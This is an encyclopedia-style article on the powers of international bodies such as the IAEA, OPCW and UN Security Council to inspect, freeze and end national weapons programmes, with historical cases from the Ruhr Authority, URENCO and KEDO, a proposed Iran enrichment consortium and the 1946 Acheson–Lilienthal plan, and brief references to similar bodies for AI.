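# International institutions for verifying and terminating national technology programmes

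## What an international body can be empowered to do

International institutions for verifying and terminating national technology programmes are bodies to which states give some control over a dangerous technology. A national programme is a state's organised effort to develop or produce that technology, including the sites, equipment, materials, staff and budget involved. Most such institutions so far have dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or with missiles. Since 2023, researchers and company heads have discussed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five older security agreements for lessons on governing AI.

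States have mostly shared control of technology through joint projects or prohibition bodies. In a joint project, several states fund, staff and govern a single undertaking, as European states do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva. A prohibition body can forbid, inspect or dismantle programmes inside states. The main examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has applied the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. An American plan of 1946 would have combined the two forms in one authority that owned the dangerous nuclear plants, but states never agreed to it.

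A joint project does not by itself stop anyone from doing the same work at home. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) empowers CERN to build and run laboratories and sponsor scientific cooperation, and bars it from military work. A member state may withhold any information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. CERN's laboratories must also avoid, where they can, duplicating research that members' own institutes already do, so the joint project adjusts to national research.

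### Verification, and three ways to limit a programme

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments. It usually starts from a declaration, the state's formal list of the sites, materials and equipment that an agreement covers. Inspectors can visit the listed sites and check the entries. Confirming that the list is complete is harder, because a state may have left out a hidden plant. States therefore argue most about access to undeclared sites.

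Agreements also differ in how much of an activity they prohibit. A cap allows the activity up to a set limit. The START treaties, for example, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two countries inspected each other directly rather than through an international body.

A freeze stops an activity but leaves the equipment and staff in place. In July 2006, the United Nations Security Council demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all work on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, including research and development (United Nations, *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August*, 2006). Iran did not have to give up any machines, and Russia's representative described the step as an interim measure.

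The most far-reaching power is termination, which means ending a programme so that restarting it would be slow, costly and visible. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire after the war over Kuwait, required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of all its chemical and biological weapons. To keep Iraq from making more, the resolution also covered research and manufacturing facilities, barred other states from supplying parts, technology or training, and ordered a plan for continuing monitoring. It only capped Iraq's missiles, requiring Iraq to give up those with a range above 150 kilometres and letting it keep the rest.

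Most of these technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An international body can therefore seldom ban the technology outright. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous use because the technology itself does not determine it.

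### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The most limited power states can give an international body is to receive reports. Some agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, do not grant even that. The convention has no counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW, and its members share information voluntarily. The IAEA's founding Statute, by contrast, lets the agency call for progress reports and require operating records that account for nuclear material.

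An international body can also be empowered to inspect declared sites. Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the relevant materials. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay them. But this access covers only items under safeguards (the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check nuclear material), and only as far as the particular project or agreement requires. Article XII gives inspectors no general right to enter an unlisted building that they suspect.

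The OPCW can go to any site, through what the Chemical Weapons Convention calls a challenge inspection. Article IX, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, has the procedure:

- Any member state may request an inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, and must give the information behind its suspicion.
- The OPCW's Director-General notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry.
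- The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the Council's members, which means 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

An inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object. If the drafters had instead required a majority to approve each inspection, a suspected state could have blocked one by getting enough friends to withhold their votes. The inspected state may still shield sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. That right is a compromise on what later sections call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to espionage or attack.

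Governments, rather than inspectors, have the power to declare a breach. An IAEA inspector who finds non-compliance reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting. If it finds a breach, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. At the OPCW, the Executive Council decides whether there was a breach, and it also considers whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection.

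Neither body can legally bind a state to halt a programme against its will. The IAEA Board can call for a remedy, and it asked Iran to suspend enrichment before the Security Council took up the matter. The Council then acted, in the words of resolution 1696, "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA".

Very few bodies have held the power to remove or destroy equipment. The IAEA's Statute lets it ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or a member supplied, which is of little use against a programme that a state has built from its own resources. The OPCW oversees and verifies the destruction of declared weapons and plants, but member states carry it out. Security Council resolution 687 went much further in Iraq. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could inspect sites that it chose itself. Iraq had to hand over its chemical and biological items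 to the commission for destruction and destroy its longer-range missiles under the commission's supervision. The IAEA received exclusive control over any Iraqi nuclear material usable in weapons, and could have it removed. The agency's additional powers came from the Council's mandate rather than its own Statute, and applied only to Iraq.

Punishment is the strongest power on the scale, though its weaker forms are common. The IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of all its members, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows the OPCW's members to restrict or suspend a state's rights under the treaty and to recommend collective measures. They must bring particularly grave cases before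 the United Nations. Only the Security Council can impose economic sanctions on all states' behalf or authorise force. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) similarly describes the IAEA as inspecting and evaluating evidence while leaving discipline to others.

| Power | CERN | IAEA, under its Statute | OPCW | UN inspectors in Iraq | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
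| Inspect declared sites | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through other bodies |
| Inspect any site | No | No general right | Yes, at a member's request | Yes | Through other bodies |
| Declare a breach | No | Yes, by Board vote | Yes, by Executive Council | No, they reported to the Council | Yes, as a threat to peace |
| Order a halt | No | Can only call for one | Can only request one | No | Yes |
| Remove or destroy equipment | No | Can ask for supplied items back | Oversees destruction by the owner | Yes | Through other bodies |
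| Punish | No | Suspends membership rights | Suspends treaty rights | No | Sanctions or force |

The right-hand column depends on the others. The Council has no permanent staff of weapons inspectors, and it gets its evidence from agencies such as the IAEA or from commissions it sets up. It also relies on governments to apply its sanctions through their own national laws.

### Consent, Chapter VII and the veto

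A state is bound by these powers only if it has agreed to them. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and showed aggressive intent. The court declined to rule on that complaint, holding that international law limits any state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". A programme can therefore alarm all of a country's neighbours without breaking international law.

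Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, printed in the United Nations' *Treaties and Third States* (1980), provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. Under Article 35, a state outside the treaty can take on an obligation from it only by accepting it expressly and in writing. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the consent rule to the sovereignty and independence of states but notes that it is not absolute.

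A state's membership in the IAEA does not by itself give inspectors a right of entry. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the safeguards provisions are "not self-executing": a state can join the agency without accepting safeguards, and can accept safeguards without joining. A state usually consents through a separate agreement with the agency. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, promise to conclude one. The legal basis has not changed since the 1950s, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) still describes the IAEA as exercising authority over a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request.

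States can, however, consent in advance. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention agrees to challenge inspections, and if it later objects to one, its objection has no legal force. Designing a prohibition body well depends largely on getting this consent early, before any government knows which states will be inspected.

The United Nations Charter contains the broadest advance consent. Article 2 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members and bars it from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under that chapter, the Security Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then call for provisional measures to keep matters from getting worse (Article 40), impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and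 communications (Article 41), and, if those are inadequate, use force (Article 42). Under Article 25, all members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that voted against them or had no seat when the Council voted.

The Security Council used this power in Resolution 1696 against a state that claimed a treaty right. Iran argued that its earlier suspension of enrichment had been voluntary, and that Article IV of the NPT protected an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Its representative told the Council that the resolution violated both the treaty and international law. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) answered that, whatever the merits of these arguments before the vote, the resolution superseded them. That seems right about what Iran was then obliged to do. But the Council had acted under Article 40 of the UN Charter, whose measures are "without prejudice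 to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned", so the resolution required Iran to suspend enrichment without deciding whether it had a right to enrich.

The Security Council may prefer to have a state's formal consent even when it acts under Chapter VII. The formal ceasefire in resolution 687 took effect only once Iraq officially notified the United Nations that it accepted the terms, which it did three days after the vote, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Iraq consented under heavy pressure, since the alternative was no ceasefire, and its consent gave the inspectors little indication of how it would treat them.

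The main limit on the Council's use of Chapter VII is its voting rule. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Elected members have no veto, so resolution 687 passed despite Cuba's vote against it, and resolution 1696 passed despite Qatar's.

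A permanent member that dislikes a proposal can also abstain, and the United Nations' *Voting System* confirms that the proposal then passes if it has nine votes. The Charter asks for the "concurring votes of the permanent members", which suggests a stricter rule, but it is settled practice that an abstention does not block a resolution. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a handbook, records that resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. A resolution against a national programme can therefore pass without the support of all five permanent members, as long as none of them vetoes it.

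Permanent members of the Security Council sometimes block action to protect their partners. Wasil recounts that after the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, stricter measures failed in the Council, where Russia backed Syria. Since 2015, negotiators have had one way to reverse the veto's effect, the snapback rule, under which suspended sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them suspended.

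Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a demand to halt its own programme, an inspection mandate on its own territory or sanctions against itself, so any limit on what the five permanent members build requires their agreement.

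## Setting up a joint project

Governments that want to develop a technology together must agree on who owns the plant, where it stands, who works in it and who gets what it produces. They must also decide whether members will give up or limit their own work in the same field, because otherwise the joint project adds one more programme to the national ones.

### Ownership, site, staff and results

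The legal owner of a plant does not necessarily control it. CERN owns its laboratories. Its member states fund them roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote. The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), which six Western European states set up in 1952, left every mine and steelworks with its existing owner, public or private, and regulated what the owners did.

Legal ownership of a uranium enrichment plant offers little protection against seizure by the host state, which controls the police and the army. In *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, and Clawson (2025) advised American negotiators to assume that Iran could later seize any centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) on its soil, whatever the legal restrictions and whoever first operated them. Seizure was little concern to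 CERN's founders when they chose Geneva in 1952, because a host that seized a particle accelerator would gain a research tool but no material for a bomb.

People who build and run a plant learn how to build another one at home. A joint project can guard against this by splitting the work, so that one member mines the uranium, a second converts it into the gas that centrifuges need and a third makes the fuel. It can also run the plant as what Nephew and Clawson call a "black box". For example, URENCO, an enrichment company that West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom created in 1971, operates a plant in the United States in which Americans have no access to the centrifuge technology.

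In the most cautious arrangement, a state is only an investor, paying for a share and receiving fuel in return. Iran tried this in 1974, when it bought Sweden's 10 percent share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent the company more than $1 billion. According to Nephew and Clawson, Iran never received its share of the enriched uranium. After long court battles, France agreed in 1986 to repay the money and did so in 1991. Iranian officials say American pressure on France was to blame, and they still cite Eurodif as the reason they cannot depend on foreign suppliers.

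CERN avoids quarrels of this kind because its convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Its members also gave up no research of their own. By contrast, the American plan of 1946 would have banned national control of dangerous nuclear plants. In projects between these extremes, members keep their national industries but accept common limits on them. Western European governments tried two such arrangements on the same coalfield within three years.

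### The Ruhr under two authorities

The mines and steelworks of the Ruhr, in western Germany, had supplied the German armies in both world wars. From February 1947, France pressed its allies for an international organisation to manage the region's industries and distribute their output. According to *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a history by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, Britain and the United States wanted Ruhr coal and steel for Europe's recovery and did not want France to replace Germany as the Continent's leading industrial power.

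The compromise was the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr*, which the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed in London on 28 April 1949. West Germany did not yet have a government that could sign it. The Authority divided the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export by setting minimum exports. To check German compliance, it could demand reports, question officials and companies, and examine records and installations.

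The Authority's council had fifteen votes: three each for France, Britain, the United States and Germany, and one for each of the other members. Most decisions needed eight votes, and a few needed twelve. Until a German government took on the agreement's obligations, the occupying powers also cast Germany's three votes, so together they had enough to pass either kind. Only the signatory governments could vote on whether Germany had defaulted, and they could order it to suspend a measure immediately, before hearing its objections.

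Most Germans opposed the Authority, and many saw it as a thinly disguised arm of the occupation. They also objected that France was profiting from the Ruhr's coal while the Allies kept dismantling factories there that competed with French ones. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in September 1949, was willing to accept international control of heavy industry if his neighbours accepted it too. As a condition for recognising the Authority, he asked the Allies to extend it to the industrial regions of France, Belgium and Luxembourg.

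On 9 May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join (European Union, *Schuman declaration*, 1950). France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the European Coal and Steel Community treaty in April 1951, and it took effect in July 1952.

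| | Ruhr Authority | Coal and Steel Community |
|---|---|---|
| Industry covered | The Ruhr's | That of all six members |
| Who decided | Delegates of governments, by weighted votes | Nine officials independent of governments, by majority |
| German share | Three of fifteen votes, which the occupiers cast at first | Two of the nine officials |
| Main powers | Setting minimum exports, ending discriminatory trade practices | Banning subsidies and cartels, taxing output, setting quotas in a crisis |
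| Who judged a breach | The other governments, without Germany | The High Authority, with appeal to a court |

West Germany had practical reasons to prefer the new body. The Harvard Crimson's *Watch on the Rhine*, written soon after Schuman's proposal, predicted that the Allied quota on German steel production would gradually loosen. It also expected the plan to virtually nullify a French agreement on the Saar, another German coal region, that many Germans resented. Schuman promised Adenauer that the Ruhr Authority would disappear once a common market in coal and steel existed, and it formally ended its work on 27 May 1952. In effect, France gained German consent by putting its own mines and mills under the same rules.

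Equal treatment is probably the main reason the ECSC fared better than the Ruhr Authority, but other factors complicate the comparison. The Ruhr Authority was already losing its purpose as coal and steel shortages eased, and its tasks overlapped with those of the Allied High Commission, which supervised the West German government. The German Social Democrats, who had resented the Ruhr Authority, also voted against the ECSC. Equal treatment also reduced membership, since Britain held three votes in the Ruhr Authority, which controlled German industry, but declined to join the ECSC, which would have bound British industry too.

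### Armies and atoms

The United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. In October 1950 the French government responded by proposing a joint army, so that there would be no separate German one. The six ECSC members signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on the day the Ruhr Authority closed. The treaty put arms production under a common commissariat, and members would have needed its licence to make weapons.

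The European Defence Community treaty required France to give up much more than the ECSC had. France would have lost separate control of most of its army in Europe, and its young atomic programme would have needed the commissariat's permission to make a weapon. By the summer of 1954, four of the six members had ratified the treaty. On 30 August, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop it, without a full debate on its contents. Gaullist deputies opposed dissolving the national army, and Communists opposed rearming Germany.

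The substitute that governments agreed on that autumn had less equal terms. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), and Adenauer promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on German soil, a promise France and Britain did not make. So a state may accept a limit that binds it alone if it gets enough in exchange, although in 1954 West Germany was still partly occupied and had little to bargain with.

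When the same six states created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, they kept defence out of it. Under its treaty, the Community owns the special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that its members produce or import. But whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it, so the Community's ownership mainly provides a legal basis for accounting and inspection. This ownership is also limited to material under Euratom's safeguards, which do not cover material that a member is processing for defence. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, while it was a member of Euratom.

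### URENCO and the theft of its designs

URENCO's three founding governments agreed to pool their research on centrifuges and supervise the company through a joint committee. They built plants at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and later Gronau in Germany. URENCO had the worst known leak of technology, but it still sells enriched uranium to power companies around the world, and Nephew and Clawson call it perhaps the most effective nuclear consortium over the long term.

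Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner. His employers had him translate technical documents, including German centrifuge designs, and let him visit the plant at Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan later provided the designs to Iran and Libya, among others. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, acknowledged in 2005 that Khan had also sent centrifuges to North Korea.

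It is unclear how far URENCO's shared structure was to blame. Khan got in through a Dutch subcontractor with lax security, and a purely Dutch programme might have hired the same firm. But the more advanced design he copied was German, and it was in Amsterdam because the partners were sharing their work. Once they pooled their research, each partner's secrets were only as safe as the least careful partner kept them. In the United States, URENCO keeps Americans away from its technology, which is a safeguard against a repeat.

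### North Korea and KEDO

In the 1990s, the United States and its allies offered to build two power reactors for North Korea if it shut down the plants that could supply plutonium for bombs. They set up a joint project, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors. North Korea was not a member of KEDO.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month, in its first declaration to the agency, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Technicians dissolve used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, which leaves liquid waste. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching mixtures of isotopes. In North Korea's samples they did not match, which suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet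 on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In a document published by the United Nations (1995), North Korea said the mismatch arose because solution from an early extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank.

Samples from other waste stores might have settled the matter. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that looked like such stores and were missing from North Korea's declaration. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had disguised the structures by planting trees and using other camouflage. Late in 1992, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked to visit both sites and take samples. North Korea's atomic energy minister replied, according to the IAEA, that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit. The government later refused all access, saying the buildings were military.

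In February 1993, Blix demanded a special inspection, the procedure in the safeguards agreement for going beyond routine access. North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in breach on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In May 1994 its technicians hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its working reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. North Korea left the IAEA the next month.

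Former US President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that June and defused the crisis, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze five nuclear facilities, including its working reactor, two unfinished larger ones and the plant that extracted plutonium. It also promised to eventually dismantle its plutonium-producing reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors and, until the first was running, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. Plutonium from light-water reactors is harder to divert to weapons, and North Korea could not make their fuel itself. Before it received the reactors' key nuclear components, North Korea had to comply fully with IAEA safeguards, which meant clearing up the 1992 discrepancy.

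KEDO mainly solved a funding problem. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, puts the estimated cost of the reactors at $4.6 billion, which the United States would not pay alone. South Korea offered 70 percent and Japan about $1 billion, which left some $400 million unfunded. North Korea was to repay the cost over 20 years without interest, though some people at KEDO doubted that it would. The fuel oil was harder to fund. The US secretary of state had told Congress to expect costs of $20–30 million a year, which proved far too low, and the Republicans who controlled Congress from 1995 were mostly hostile to the deal. The European Union joined KEDO in 1997 and gave $15 million a year for five years in return for a seat on its Executive Board, but the oil still often arrived late.

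The construction work went better than the politics around it. None of KEDO's three founding members had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so its staff entered the country on KEDO identity cards instead of passports. They levelled a mountainside at Kumho, on the northeast coast, and built a port, roads and housing. When North Korea withdrew its labourers in 2001 to demand higher pay, KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan. KEDO's members also quarrelled with each other. Japanese officials held up an environmental report until KEDO removed the name "East Sea" for the water that Japan calls the Sea of Japan. Aoki concludes that disputes like these never threatened the project. But the existing electricity grid could not have carried the output of even one reactor, and nobody had agreed to pay for a new one, which would have cost more than $1 billion.

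Workers poured the concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, although the Agreed Framework had aimed to finish that reactor in 2003. The IAEA's verification of North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration was also behind schedule. In September 2000, the agency had estimated that this would take three to four years. To finish before the key components were due in mid-2005, inspectors would have had to start by mid-2002 at the latest, but North Korea would not discuss the work.

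The deal collapsed that autumn. On 16 October, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Enrichment is a second route to a bomb, and it did not require any of the frozen plants. On 14 November, KEDO's board decided to stop oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. North Korea announced on 12 December that it was ending the freeze in response. Ten days later it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003, it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and KEDO closed the same year.

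The extent of North Korea's enrichment programme in 2002 remained in dispute, but in 2010 the country showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge plant. The freeze did keep the Yongbyon reactor and the plutonium plant idle for eight years under continuous monitoring. But inspectors had no way to look for centrifuges elsewhere, and the discrepancy that started the crisis had gone unexplained from 1992 to 2002. KEDO's members had no influence over either problem, because KEDO could build reactors but had no right to inspect anything. Once they stopped the oil shipments, North Korea had little reason to continue the freeze.

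### A consortium for Iran

A joint project was also one of the last compromises considered before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran claimed a right to enrich uranium, while American officials said publicly that it must stop and dismantle its enrichment plants. In spring 2025, Omani mediators suggested that a regional consortium could enrich uranium for civilian use under IAEA and American monitoring, and the United States adopted the idea, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Other reports credited Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, with proposing it.

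The American offer of 31 May 2025 was milder than Washington's public position. As Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described it, Iran would have stopped developing new centrifuges, built no new enrichment plants and taken its underground ones out of operation for an agreed period. It could have continued enriching uranium above ground for a time, at first to only 3 percent. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Possible partners in the joint project included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey.

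The offer did not settle where the consortium's plant would be. The United States wanted it outside Iran. *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (Axios, 2025) quotes a senior Iranian official who said a consortium abroad was "certainly doomed to fail", but one inside Iran might be worth considering. On 4 June, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the offer and called a halt to enrichment inside Iran "out of the question", according to *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025). Later that month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

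An article in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, argued that a consortium would give Iran's Arab neighbours a stake in upholding a deal and a source of fuel for their own planned reactors. It mentioned suggestions that Iran could make the centrifuges while the enrichment took place in a neutral country or on an Iranian island. Nephew and Clawson saw no regional need for the fuel. They added that a plant in Iran creates a possible path to a bomb whoever runs it, and that Iran could take foreign staff hostage. Their objection seems to outweigh the case for a consortium if the plant is on an island, which Iranian forces could easily occupy. It is weaker against a plant abroad, but Iran had reason to distrust that arrangement after Eurodif.

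In February 2026, as American forces gathered near Iran, officials in Tehran showed renewed interest in the consortium proposed the year before. Two of them told *The New York Times* that Iran favoured it, according to Ben Ari's *Iranian officials say Tehran may suspend or shut down nuclear program*. On 22 February, *The Jerusalem Post* carried a Reuters report in which a senior official said Iran would seriously consider helping to create a consortium. It would also send half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and dilute the rest. In return, the United States would have to lift sanctions and recognise Iran's right to peaceful enrichment.

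Other accounts of Iran's offer differed, and nearly all came from unnamed officials. VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium* relayed a report in *The Guardian* in which Iranian sources said nobody had raised a consortium in the talks. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* described a plan to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years, then join a regional consortium and enrich to only 1.5 percent, for medical research. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reported that under the proposal Iran presented in Geneva on 26 February, Iran would have paused for several years, then enriched to as much as 20 percent, using up to 30 linked groups of advanced centrifuges, without stockpiling the enriched gas. Davenport's summary does not mention a consortium.

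American negotiators were by then asking for much more than they had in May 2025. They wanted a permanent agreement under which Iran would dismantle its three main nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and hand over its enriched uranium. A consortium with a plant in Iran could not meet those terms. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting.

By November 2026, the two governments were exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. Araghchi was willing to discuss the stockpile but ruled out sending it abroad. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

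## The 1946 plan for an authority to own atomic energy

Iran and the United States could not agree on where to put a jointly owned enrichment plant, partly because the host government might seize it. In 1946, American advisers had proposed a more sweeping answer to the same problem. One international body would own all the world's dangerous nuclear plants, spread them among many countries and forbid anyone else to build one, making it both a joint project and a prohibition body.

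In January 1946, five months after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Its Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the talks. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, their chairman, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three company executives. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They called it "a place to begin" rather than a final plan.

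### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system in which states would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. After studying the details, they unanimously rejected it. Because nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, inspectors would have to judge what the owner of each mine, enrichment plant or reactor intended.

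They would also need a very large staff. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check meters and keep track of scientists, engineers and probably students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that only policed would also fall behind the technology, and could not recognise a new kind of plant without knowing the principle behind it.

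The political problems seemed worse still. Foreign inspectors would question a government's good faith every day, in front of its own citizens. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme.

The consultants still wanted inspection, but inspectors would have much less to look for. If an international body were the only lawful operator, a uranium mine or plutonium reactor run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would therefore only have to discover that it existed. A government could hide one site, but the consultants thought it could not hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb.

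This reasoning depended on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions and that an authority could therefore survey and control them. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) points out that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. A mining engineer in the American delegation had doubted at the time that anyone could manage all the sources.

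### What the authority would own and what it would license

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on every activity that could supply the raw materials for a bomb, produce its explosive or assemble the weapon. Barnard and colleagues put four activities on the list:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, which can be turned into an explosive once some uranium is available;
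- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

They included the research because the authority had to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

Governments and companies could do the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine without restriction, and the authority would license small research reactors and, some years later, certain power stations. It would lease the fuel to the operators but keep ownership of it, and the lease would give its staff a right of entry. Its engineers would notice any misuse when they visited to advise the operators. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could then ask the state to open the site.

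The plan to license power stations depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a state could remove the substance, but estimated that it would need two or three years to make a few weapons from one reactor's fuel. According to Wu, nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice by 1972. Without it, the plan would have had to reserve much more of the nuclear power industry for the authority.

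### Spreading the plants among countries

In 1946 the large atomic plants were all in the United States, so other countries had only American good intentions to protect them. Barnard and colleagues proposed that the authority build similar plants and keep stockpiles in other countries until there was a "strategic balance". They did not expect the authority to defend its property, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host state's army.

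The plan relied on a balance of plants among countries for protection. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar plants on their own soil. According to Wu, one member of the drafting group imagined a ruler who sent soldiers to drive out the authority's staff. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and during that time the other member countries would go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first.

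The plan would therefore have given warning of a seizure but could not have prevented one, as Lilienthal conceded. It would also have put bomb-making plants in countries that had none, so if the authority collapsed, more governments could have built weapons than before. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway, within five to twenty years.

### Who would disarm first

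Acheson's committee wanted the report to explain how the United States would move from its monopoly to international control. The consultants were reluctant because they feared a schedule of cautious stages would suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Vannevar Bush, a science adviser on the committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. He said that if the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

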